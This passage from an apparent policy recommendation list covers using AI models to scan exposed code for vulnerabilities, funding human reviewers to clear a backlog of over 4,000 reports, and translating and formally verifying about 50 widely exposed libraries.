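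3. **Over the first year,** developers should search exposed code with the best model they can get, and funders should pay for enough reviewers to fix what it finds.
4. **Over the next one to five years,** engineers should translate the 50 or so most exposed libraries, and prove safety properties for the parts that read hostile data.

Money for step three should fund reviewers before more scanning, at least in open source. Maintainers already have more than 4,000 reports to work through, and another scan would mostly add to that backlog.
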